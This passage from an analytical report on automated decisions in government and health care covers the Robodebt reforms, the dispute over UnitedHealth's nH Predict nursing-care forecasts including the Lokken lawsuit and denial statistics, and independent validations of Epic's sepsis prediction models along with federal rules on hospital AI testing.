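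The most plausible account combines all three explanations. The scheme began with an honest mistake about the law. Lies then got it past Social Services in 2015 and the Ombudsman in 2017. The institutional explanation is still needed for the years between and after, when people with no part in the deception kept providing evidence, and the departments were too committed to the savings, and later to their own denials, to act on it.

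### The reforms that followed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address the points where evidence had disappeared. It recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law, and that departments attach any legal advice on that question. It also recommended that officials who leave legal advice in draft finalize it within three months or record why not, and that department heads have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations. By February 2026 the government had implemented the recommendations on budget legal advice and on the Ombudsman, and most of those on government lawyers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered these measures sufficient to prevent a repetition of the corrupt conduct it had found, and made no recommendations of its own.

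The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules that outside experts could examine, and a body with power to audit such systems. These proposals go further than attaching legal advice to a budget submission, which would not stop a lawful system from making bad decisions. In March 2026 the independent member of parliament Chaney, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decision-making in government.

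## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and the cost of nursing care

nH Predict is a program that forecasts how long an elderly patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurance and services company, uses it through a subsidiary called naviHealth. In November 2023 patients and their families sued, alleging that the company lets the forecast decide when to stop paying for care. UnitedHealth denies this. Unlike Robodebt, nH Predict has not been the subject of a completed public inquiry, and the lawsuit has not reached trial. The public evidence consists mainly of news reports, a Senate staff investigation and sworn statements by the company's own managers. No court has decided whether the forecast determines coverage.

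### Why shorter stays save insurers money

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and older. Traditional Medicare pays hospitals and nursing facilities for the care they provide. Under Medicare Advantage, the private alternative, the government pays an insurer a set amount for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. The insurer must cover nearly everything traditional Medicare covers, but it generally keeps any money it doesn't spend. By 2023 more than 30 million people, over half of those eligible, were in a private plan.

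Recovery in a nursing facility costs far more than recovery at home. In *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations calculated that in 2022 traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 for an average stay in a skilled nursing facility and $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. Private plans negotiate their own prices, so their savings differ. If a plan paid a facility $500 a day, for example, ending a stay ten days sooner would save it $5,000 without changing its income from the government.

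The company answers that the program is meant to create this incentive. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) cites a 1997 congressional report that expected private plans to help contain Medicare's costs. It also quotes a 2023 statement by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, that insurers' reviews help to "reduce inappropriate utilization." This seems a sound defense of the motive. An insurer has no duty to pay for weeks in a facility that a patient doesn't need, and less care is not always worse. The Senate staff acknowledge studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less care after hospital and did as well or better, for example by returning to hospital less often. But most of those studies used data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealth's insurance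 arm, UnitedHealthcare, hired naviHealth.

The savings do not necessarily reach the public either. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited a projection that the government would spend $76 billion more on Medicare Advantage members that year than it would have spent on them under traditional Medicare.

### What the program forecasts and who may refuse care

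naviHealth began managing care after hospital for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. Its program compares a patient with similar patients from the past. From these it estimates the length of the stay, how much physical function the patient will regain, how much therapy they will need, what help they will need at home and how likely they are to go back to hospital.

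Some uses of such a forecast clearly help patients. A nurse who expects someone to go home in two weeks can order a shower rail and arrange visits before the discharge. Staff also use the forecast to help decide when to check whether the patient still qualifies for coverage. To qualify, a patient must need daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that only a nursing facility can practically provide.

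According to the company, about 2,000 nurses and therapists carry out the first review. Roughly 460 of them handle requests for admission, and 1,500, called care coordinators, follow patients who are already in a facility. They can approve care but can't deny it. If they can't establish that the care is medically necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, a licensed physician who has had 8 to 12 weeks of company training. Medical directors, the equivalent of about 122 working full time, make every decision to deny care by applying Medicare's criteria to the patient's records. The company says none of them uses nH Predict to do so.

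naviHealth therefore makes two separate decisions about nursing facilities: whether a patient may enter one, and when payment for the stay should end. The lawsuit is mainly about the ending of stays, but nearly all the published statistics are about admissions. nH Predict had a role in admissions too until May 2023. When staff referred a request to a medical director, they also ran an nH Predict report. UnitedHealth Group maintains that medical directors never relied on these reports to refuse admission. The paragraph it cites for this, from a manager's sworn declaration, confirms that staff ran the reports but does not describe what the physicians did with them.

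### News reports and the Senate investigation

In November 2023, as part of a series on naviHealth, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pushed employees to follow the algorithm by setting targets that tied the length of patients' stays to its forecasts. If so, the rule that coordinators may not deny care protects patients less than it seems to. A coordinator with a target to meet has a reason to refer a patient to a medical director when the predicted stay ends, even if the patient has barely improved. The company has agreed to produce documents to show that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they denied, but this would not address the reported targets, which applied to the coordinators who referred cases.

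The Senate staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents supplied by three large insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. They examined prior authorization, the process in which an insurer decides whether to cover care before the patient receives it. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019, 10.9 percent in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Over the same period, its denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the rate rose ninefold, to 12.6 percent.

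Changes in patients or in Medicare's rules do not easily explain such a rise. The admission criteria had stayed much the same since 2019, except that the government relaxed some of them during the pandemic, which should have led to fewer denials. The staff also found no sign that members needed less care than before. But the timing alone doesn't show that nH Predict caused the rise. UnitedHealthcare was changing its review process in several ways at once, and the combined figures include types of facility for which the company says naviHealth doesn't use the program.

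The documents on automation are mostly about tools other than nH Predict. In March 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee considered a model that sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those that needed human review. According to the minutes, testing had produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate," meaning more denials. The minutes also attribute the increase to the discovery of evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month. The explanation may be correct, since a tool that finds overlooked records will sometimes find reasons to refuse. Physicians with no stake in the project could check it by re-examining a sample of the extra denials. Without such a check, a committee could interpret almost any rise in denials as an improvement in accuracy.

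The staff report shows that in December 2022 a working group at the company explored whether machine learning could predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. The company could use such a tool to catch weak denials before they reached patients, or to find patients who would not appeal. UnitedHealth Group describes the tool as only proposed.

A CVS document comes closest to showing that savings determined a decision. CVS said in a presentation for a March 2022 meeting that it had "de-prioritized" a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward." The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations quotes nothing as explicit from UnitedHealthcare's files.

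The staff concluded that the insurers were intentionally targeting expensive care to increase profits, and that the data were troubling whether software or people had made the decisions. This is the judgment of one party's investigators and was not tested at trial. A UnitedHealthcare spokesperson, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*, accused the staff of mischaracterizing the company's clinical practices and "ignoring CMS criteria demanding greater scrutiny around post-acute care." The staff concede part of this, acknowledging that no law requires an insurer to deny every kind of care at the same rate and that admission to these facilities has its own criteria.

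### Does the algorithm have a 90 percent error rate?

The best-known claim about nH Predict, that it is wrong 90 percent of the time, comes from the lawsuit and still circulates. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, responded to a post that had presented the claim as breaking news almost three years after the plaintiffs filed their complaint. The figure is based on the share of appealed denials that the company or a judge reversed. Very few patients appeal, so it cannot be the error rate for all denials.

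Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, ten patients appeal and nine of them win. The reversal rate is 90 percent, but nobody has re-examined the other 990 cases. If all of those denials were correct, the insurer made 9 mistakes in 1,000. If all of them were wrong, it made 999. More generally, let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every reversal corrects a mistake, the overall error rate is

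*e* = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

The plaintiffs' figure is an estimate of *r*. When *a* is small, *e* depends almost entirely on *u*, about which *r* reveals very little.

Real data narrow the range of possible error rates only slightly. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report from the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. Patients or their providers appealed 18 percent of denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials. Out of 1,000 denials, that means 180 appeals, 171 reversals and 820 denials that nobody appealed. The overall error rate could be anything from 17.1 percent, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 99.1 percent, if they were all wrong.

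People don't appeal at random, so the denials they never appealed may differ from the ones they did. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make the remaining denials sounder than the reversed ones. But the frailest patients may have the strongest claims and be the least able to pursue them.

Even the 171 reversals may not all have corrected mistakes, because an appeal can include records that the first reviewer never saw. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* suggests another reason an insurer might reverse a denial. If the insurer upholds it, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to grant them.

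To measure errors, qualified people must review a random sample of all denials. According to the Senate staff, the inspector general did this for denials from 2019 and found that 13 percent of the refused prior authorization requests had met Medicare's rules. That figure covers many kinds of care and many insurers, so it isn't nH Predict's error rate either, but it shows how much the result from a sample of all denials can differ from an estimate based on successful appeals.

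nH Predict forecasts a number of days, and a physician signs the denial, so the 90 percent claim also conflates a denial with the algorithm's output. Measuring the program's own errors would require comparing the days it forecast with the days patients needed, preferably for patients whose stays the forecast had not influenced.

The reversal figures are still damaging to UnitedHealthcare, which reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed denials for skilled nursing admission. Either many of the first decisions were poor, or the company abandons decisions it believes are right when patients appeal. In both cases, patients with the same condition get different care depending on whether they appeal. Each reversal also gives the company a reason to re-examine its first reviews, yet its denial rate for these facilities was 12.9 percent in June 2024, slightly higher than in 2022.

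### High denial rates without nH Predict

The inspector general's reports suggest that the algorithm alone does not explain naviHealth's denials. The requests for skilled nursing admission in the review date from June 2024, 13 months after naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for admissions. naviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14 percent of those, compared with 11 percent for insurers that did the work themselves and 9 percent for other contractors.

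The companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals, which treat critically ill patients for extended periods. naviHealth denied 68 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73 percent for long-term acute care, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. UnitedHealthcare as a whole denied 66 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with an average of 41 percent among 16 smaller insurers. The AHA, which represents American hospitals, notes that across all the insurers, 43 percent of appealed rehabilitation denials and 36 percent of appealed long-term hospital denials were reversed.

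The company has sworn that it doesn't use nH Predict for either kind of facility. If that is true, naviHealth's highest published denial rates are for care where the program isn't used. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing admissions also didn't fall after naviHealth stopped running the reports. This is weak evidence, because it compares a single month with a full year, and because UnitedHealthcare was seeking to send more requests through naviHealth in late 2022, which could have hidden a fall. Instructions, training or financial pressure may matter more for admissions than the software does. It is still unclear whether the same is true for the length of stays, where naviHealth still uses the forecast. The July 2026 letter asked UnitedHealthcare how long patients stay before it gives notice that coverage will end, how many appeal, and how many of those who win an appeal then receive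 another notice.

The inspector general recommended that CMS collect data on individual requests, investigate the differences among contractors and correct the causes of so many reversals. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations on skilled nursing admissions. It had already tightened the rules. From January 2024, an insurer could refuse a particular kind of facility only if the patient did not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. The change had no obvious effect on UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing in June 2024.

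### When a physician's signature is a real check

UnitedHealth's defense depends on the physician who signs each denial. Many laws and policies on automated decisions rely on the same safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green argues that people are often unable to provide this oversight because they cannot reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. The requirement then makes a faulty tool look acceptable and shifts the blame to the person who signed. Green would require the institution to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works before relying on it. Green wrote about government agencies, but the argument fits Medicare Advantage insurers well because they administer a public benefit.

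naviHealth's medical directors have some of what a real check requires. They are physicians, they have the authority to approve the care, and by the company's account they work from the patient's own records. The public record doesn't show how many cases each one decides in a day, or how often they approve care that a coordinator has referred to them as doubtful. A very low approval rate could mean that coordinators refer only hopeless cases, or that the physicians are signing whatever arrives. One could distinguish the two by giving a sample of the same files to outside physicians who haven't seen the forecast. It would also help to know whether denials cluster around the forecast discharge date, although some clustering is natural if the forecast is accurate.

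A physician who never looks at nH Predict's forecast may still be unable to correct for its influence, because the forecast helps determine which cases come up for review and when. Suppose reviewers wrongly end coverage in 3 percent of reviews. A patient reviewed once has a 3 percent chance of wrongly losing coverage. If a short forecast leads to four reviews during the same stay, and the mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11 percent, even though physicians decide each case with the same care. The real effect may be small, because Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway and coordinators can change the dates that nH Predict suggests. But the forecast could have considerable influence even if, as the company says, physicians decide every denial.

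The Senate staff warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to rubber-stamp software's recommendations, even if the software is only allowed to approve requests. In the July 2026 letter, the senators asked whether UnitedHealthcare still prohibits AI from making final denials and what it had done since October 2025 to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing clinicians. The second question is more useful, since a company can keep the prohibition and still set targets that lead clinicians to deny care.

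### What the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws they relied on. He let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs allege that it broke this promise by using nH Predict instead. Tunheim allowed these claims because a court could resolve them by comparing the company's conduct with its own documents, without deciding whether a particular patient should have had another week of care.

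The two sides then fought over which internal records the company had to produce. UnitedHealth argued that its reasons for buying naviHealth were irrelevant, since the pursuit of profit is not bad faith in contract law. It also objected to disclosing coordinators' performance measures, because coordinators cannot deny care. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on March 9, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) gave the company 21 days to produce, among other things:

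- documents about the purchase of naviHealth to handle claims for care after hospital, and any projected savings on those claims;
- records of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017;
- the AI Review Board's records on nH Predict and the names of the board's members;
- documents on how the program works, its intended benefits and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions;
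- records of government investigations into its use of nH Predict or other AI tools for these claims.

The projected savings are the nearest equivalent to Robodebt's budget figures. If UnitedHealth bought naviHealth on the assumption that patients would leave nursing facilities a certain number of days sooner, evidence that they needed those days would have undermined the reason for the purchase. If it expected to save money by preventing hospital readmissions, the same evidence would have been a reason to lengthen stays. The records on pay and discipline could confirm or refute STAT's account of the targets, and show whether coordinators who kept patients longer for good medical reasons risked discipline or lower pay.

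UnitedHealth's AI Review Board is the part of the company most likely to have seen safety evidence. UnitedHealth argued that breaches of its internal AI policies were irrelevant to a contract case, but the court found the board's review of nH Predict directly relevant. The records should show when the board reviewed the program, whether it saw appeal results, and whether it had the power to stop or change anything. If the board first discussed nH Predict years after July 2019, it could not have influenced the decision to start using it. If the board demanded changes and got them, that would be good evidence for the company.

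The order also covers policies going back to January 2017, two and a half years before UnitedHealthcare started using the program. UnitedHealth objected to this too, but Elkins reasoned that a change in practice, training or incentives when the company adopted nH Predict could be circumstantial evidence of how it used the program. An investigator applying the counterfactual test would also want to compare the periods before and after adoption.

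The order will probably yield better evidence about motive than about harm. The company does not have to produce nH Predict's source code, the data and rules behind it, or the medical guidelines on which it is based. Without the source code and data, outside experts can't rerun the forecasts and will have to rely largely on analyses that the company chose to make. Elkins also rejected, as too broad, a request for documents on compliance with accepted medical standards, although the company must produce anything that discusses or analyzes nH Predict. The company may also withhold figures on its overall value, revenue and profits, but these matter less, because a company's total profit is weak evidence of why it bought one subsidiary.

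An order like this is not a finding of wrongdoing. The plaintiffs had to make only an initial showing that the records were relevant, and UnitedHealth then had to show that they were not or that producing them would be an undue burden. To explain why older documents were relevant, Elkins wrote that the Senate report had confirmed that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate more than doubled after 2019, but she did not find that nH Predict had caused the rise. She expressly deferred the question of whether the company uses the program to decide coverage. The records go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the public may see little of them unless they appear in later filings or at trial.

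The dispute has since shifted to premiums. The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid because they would not have paid the same premiums had they known how the company reviewed claims. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defense under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) calls the request far too late. The plaintiffs have also asked for the bids that UnitedHealth submits to CMS to set its plans' prices, and for the data on post-hospital care used in those bids. These records could show whether the company expected shorter stays when it priced its plans, but UnitedHealth has largely objected to producing them.

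*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members. Both sides have until March 2027 to finish gathering facts, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027.

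## Hospitals and Epic's sepsis prediction model

Australian officials wanted budget savings from Robodebt, and UnitedHealth's critics suspect that the company wanted savings from nH Predict. Money was probably less important when hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis prediction model. The model came with record software they already used, professional guidelines told them to screen for sepsis, and other hospitals were adopting it too. No inquiry has published hospitals' internal records on the decision, so convenience, imitation and the vendor's influence remain suspected motives. Researchers know much more about how well the model works, because they have tested it on the records of about a million hospital visits.

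### A warning system inside the record software

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About 1.7 million American adults are hospitalized with it each year, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality. The early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many milder illnesses, so a program that detected sepsis sooner than doctors do could save lives.

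Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, which hospital staff use to write notes, order drugs and read test results. TechTarget puts Epic's share of the American acute care market in 2024 at 42 percent. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. The hospital chooses a threshold, and staff receive an alert when a patient's score reaches it. The first version used logistic regression, a method that multiplies each fact about the patient by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk.

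A hospital that kept its records in Epic already had the patient data in place and did not have to find another supplier. It also had a professional reason to want a sepsis prediction tool. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, attribute the wide adoption of automated sepsis prediction to the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, whose international guidelines strongly recommend screening. The guidelines' influence is close to the normative pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's account of isomorphism. A hospital can follow them with a tool that screens badly, and Wong, Currey and colleagues add that hospitals commonly install these tools without validating them internally.

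Survey data suggest that hospitals' use of predictive AI depends heavily on their record vendor. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 90 percent of hospitals with the market-leading vendor (almost certainly Epic, though the paper does not name it) used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 50 percent of hospitals with other vendors. Hospital size may explain part of that gap, since 96 percent of large hospitals used predictive AI but only 59 percent of small ones did, and the vendor comparison does not adjust for size. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 80 percent had models from their record vendor, 52 percent had models from other companies and 50 percent had built their own. This pattern could arise because record vendors' models are convenient or because they are better than the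 alternatives.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

In June 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known independent test of the original model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7 percent.

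The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63. The company had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

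The researchers also checked what would happen if the model raised an alert at a score of 6, which Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* notes was within Epic's recommended range. It flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent. For every 1,000 stays, that works out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
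|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff would therefore have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the model would miss two of every three sepsis patients. Doctors had also recognized most of the flagged cases themselves. The model caught 183 patients whom clinicians had not treated in time, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *External validation shows Epic sepsis model is a poor predictor of sepsis*. That is about 5 in every 1,000 stays, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

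MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified 63 percent of patients correctly, which misreads the AUC. At this threshold the model classified 80 percent correctly. A program that never raised an alert would have classified 93 percent correctly, because most patients do not have sepsis. The percentage of correct classifications is therefore a poor guide to whether a sepsis model is useful.

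Epic's figures may have been honest, but they depended on how the company defined sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong" but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The Michigan team used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare. The original model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the score could rise too late to alert them. Epic's figures therefore did not measure what doctors cared about, which was how well the model detected clinically meaningful sepsis before they suspected it.

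Later studies found much the same average performance elsewhere as at Michigan. The meta-analysis combined three studies with 922,754 patients and calculated an average AUC of 0.65. Results for individual hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of more than 800,000 hospital visits, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A hospital could not safely assume that the model would work as well for its patients as it had at another hospital.

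### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as doctors define it, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. These changes addressed the main criticisms of the first version, so the independent tests may well have influenced Epic, although it was presumably also learning from its customers.

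The 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues covers 227,091 visits at four health systems in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. The old model kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old version between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic's reported range for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, was about right this time.

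The new model still raises many false alarms. Wong and colleagues set each hospital's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases it was able to score in time. At Michigan, the model flagged about 190 of every 1,000 patients to catch 25 of 41 cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, it flagged only a little over 50 of every 1,000 to catch 11 of 18. The thresholds ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more alerts than it expected or miss far more cases.

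The 60 percent figure also leaves out some of the sickest arrivals. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Including them, the model gave a usable warning in about 42 percent of cases. This failing is less serious than it sounds, because even a warning on arrival would have come less than an hour before these patients developed sepsis.

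The results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the model's alerts may have prompted some of those orders. All four health systems had also tuned the model to their own patients beforehand, so the study doesn't show how it performs without tuning. The researchers also didn't measure whether fewer patients died.

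As of August 2025, Epic counted 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals using the new version. More than 100 organizations were still using the old one, almost three years after its replacement came out and four years after the Michigan study.

### How many hospitals test their models

The most widely quoted national figures come from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of 2,425 hospitals. Using this survey, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found that 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61 percent had tested the models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44 percent had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients than others.

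The federal survey brief by Chang and colleagues uses the same survey and adds results for 2024. It also separates hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some or a few:

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
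| Tested some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |

Testing became more thorough within a year, but the share of hospitals that did any testing hardly changed. In 2024, 79 percent also said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after putting them into use.

Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and only about half of those invited in 2024 responded. The published results do not describe what a test involved, so one hospital may have compared thousands of predictions with outcomes while another looked at a dozen charts. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, yet 15 percent of respondents did not know whether their hospital tested for accuracy, and 21 percent did not know whether it tested for bias. Only about 3 percent said that their hospital did no accuracy testing. A committee or task force was responsible for evaluating predictive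 AI at 66 percent of hospitals, and 74 percent made more than one group responsible. Several groups can check each other's work, but each can also assume that another has done the test.

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals that built their own models, earned high margins or belonged to a larger system were more likely to test. Chang and colleagues found less testing among small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals, and among critical access hospitals, which are very small hospitals in remote areas. Customers of the leading record vendor tested more than other hospitals. This counts against the idea that Epic's influence leads hospitals to stop checking, although these customers may also have more money and staff.

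The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that hospitals also scrutinize models for billing and outpatient follow-up less than those for clinical care. Billing was the fastest-growing use between 2023 and 2024, rising from 36 to 61 percent of hospitals with predictive AI. An error in a billing model is less likely to kill someone than one in a clinical model, but Nong warns that billing and scheduling tools can make it harder for patients to get care.

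### Too few staff, or too little reason to check?

Small hospitals have a good excuse for not testing the model on their own patients. A hospital needs about 85 sepsis cases to estimate, within ten percentage points either way, the share that a model catches. At the sepsis rate in the 2021 study, that means almost 1,300 stays. A rural hospital with 600 admissions a year would need more than two years of records, and someone would have to work out which patients had sepsis and when it began. Testing for bias would take longer, because each group of patients needs enough cases of its own.

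This explains why a small hospital might not measure the model's accuracy, but not why it would never look at the alerts. A nurse manager could count a month's alerts and check how many of those patients needed treatment. That would show whether staff were wasting their time, though it would not reveal the cases the model missed.

Lack of resources also can't explain most of the missing tests. Chang and colleagues' figures imply that only about a tenth of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 were independent, because few independent hospitals had adopted it. But 29 percent of the hospitals using it did not report testing all or most of their models for accuracy. Even if that 29 percent included every independent hospital using predictive AI, more than half of the group would still be hospitals that belong to larger systems. Many of these are also small, but their parent organizations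 could do the analysis for them.

The resource explanation does not fit the University of Michigan well. Its researchers had the skill and data to test the original model, and their finding that it performed poorly became the most famous criticism of it. According to the 2026 validation, all four health systems used the original model for live alerts until they switched to the new one, and Michigan switched around November 2024, more than three years after that criticism appeared.

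Michigan may have kept the model out of indifference, but keeping it could also have been a reasonable choice. If a nurse takes ten minutes to check a flagged patient, the 2021 figures imply about six hours of nursing time for each additional patient with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time. Many hospitals would accept that for a disease this dangerous, especially when no better version was available until late 2022. The trade-off is worse if the same patient sets off repeated alerts, or if nurses see so many false alerts that they start ignoring them all. Wong and colleagues do not explain why Michigan kept the model, so it is unclear whether anyone made such a calculation.

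The organizations that still used the old version in 2025 are similarly hard to judge. Some may have tested it and found that it worked, as it did fairly well at one of the four sites in the 2026 study. Others may never have checked. The institutional explanation fits this second group of hospitals, where the guideline requires a screening tool, the record vendor supplies one, and nobody has to show that it finds patients with sepsis. If a hospital switches on a model without testing it or reading anyone else's tests, its decision fails the counterfactual test, even if its managers weren't cynical and only lacked analysts.

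### What federal rules require

Federal rules have put more pressure on the companies that make clinical software than on the hospitals that use it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96 percent of hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

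A rule finalized in December 2023 required developers of certified software, starting in January 2025, to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they supplied. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them: who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it, how well it performed and what its known risks were. People call such a list a model card, or a nutrition label for AI. The rule also required developers to manage the tool's risks, but it did not require hospitals to test the tool on their own patients.

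In December 2025, less than a year after model cards became mandatory, ONC proposed abolishing both the model cards and the risk management requirement. Healthcare Dive (2025) reported that ONC had "no publicly available evidence" that the requirements had led anyone to remove a bad algorithm or test one on local data. The final rule, HTI-5, came out in October 2026. ONC dropped many of its other proposals, cutting 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had planned, but it still removed both requirements. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

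ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The first argument was, in effect, that the cards were a case of means-ends decoupling, in which developers filled them in as required and nothing happened as a result. That may be right, but less than a year was a short time to find out, and hospitals had little reason to publicize an algorithm they had quietly removed. The increase in testing between 2023 and 2024 doesn't settle the matter either, because it came before the cards were mandatory, although some hospitals may have been preparing for them.

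Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some pointed out that the cards were meant for the committees that choose and monitor software, so a doctor on a night shift would not be expected to open them. Leaving safety to the FDA is also a partial answer at best, because many of the tools inside record software fall outside its review of medical devices. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only minimum federal standard left for those tools.

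A model card would probably not have prevented the trouble with Epic's first model, because it would have reported the same company accuracy figures that misled hospitals. A careful committee might still have noticed that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, and asked for a local test before switching the model on. From December 28, hospitals that want this information will have to negotiate for it in their contracts. Large health systems can probably insist on it, but small rural hospitals have little bargaining power with their records vendor and are the least able to test the model themselves.

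## France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance

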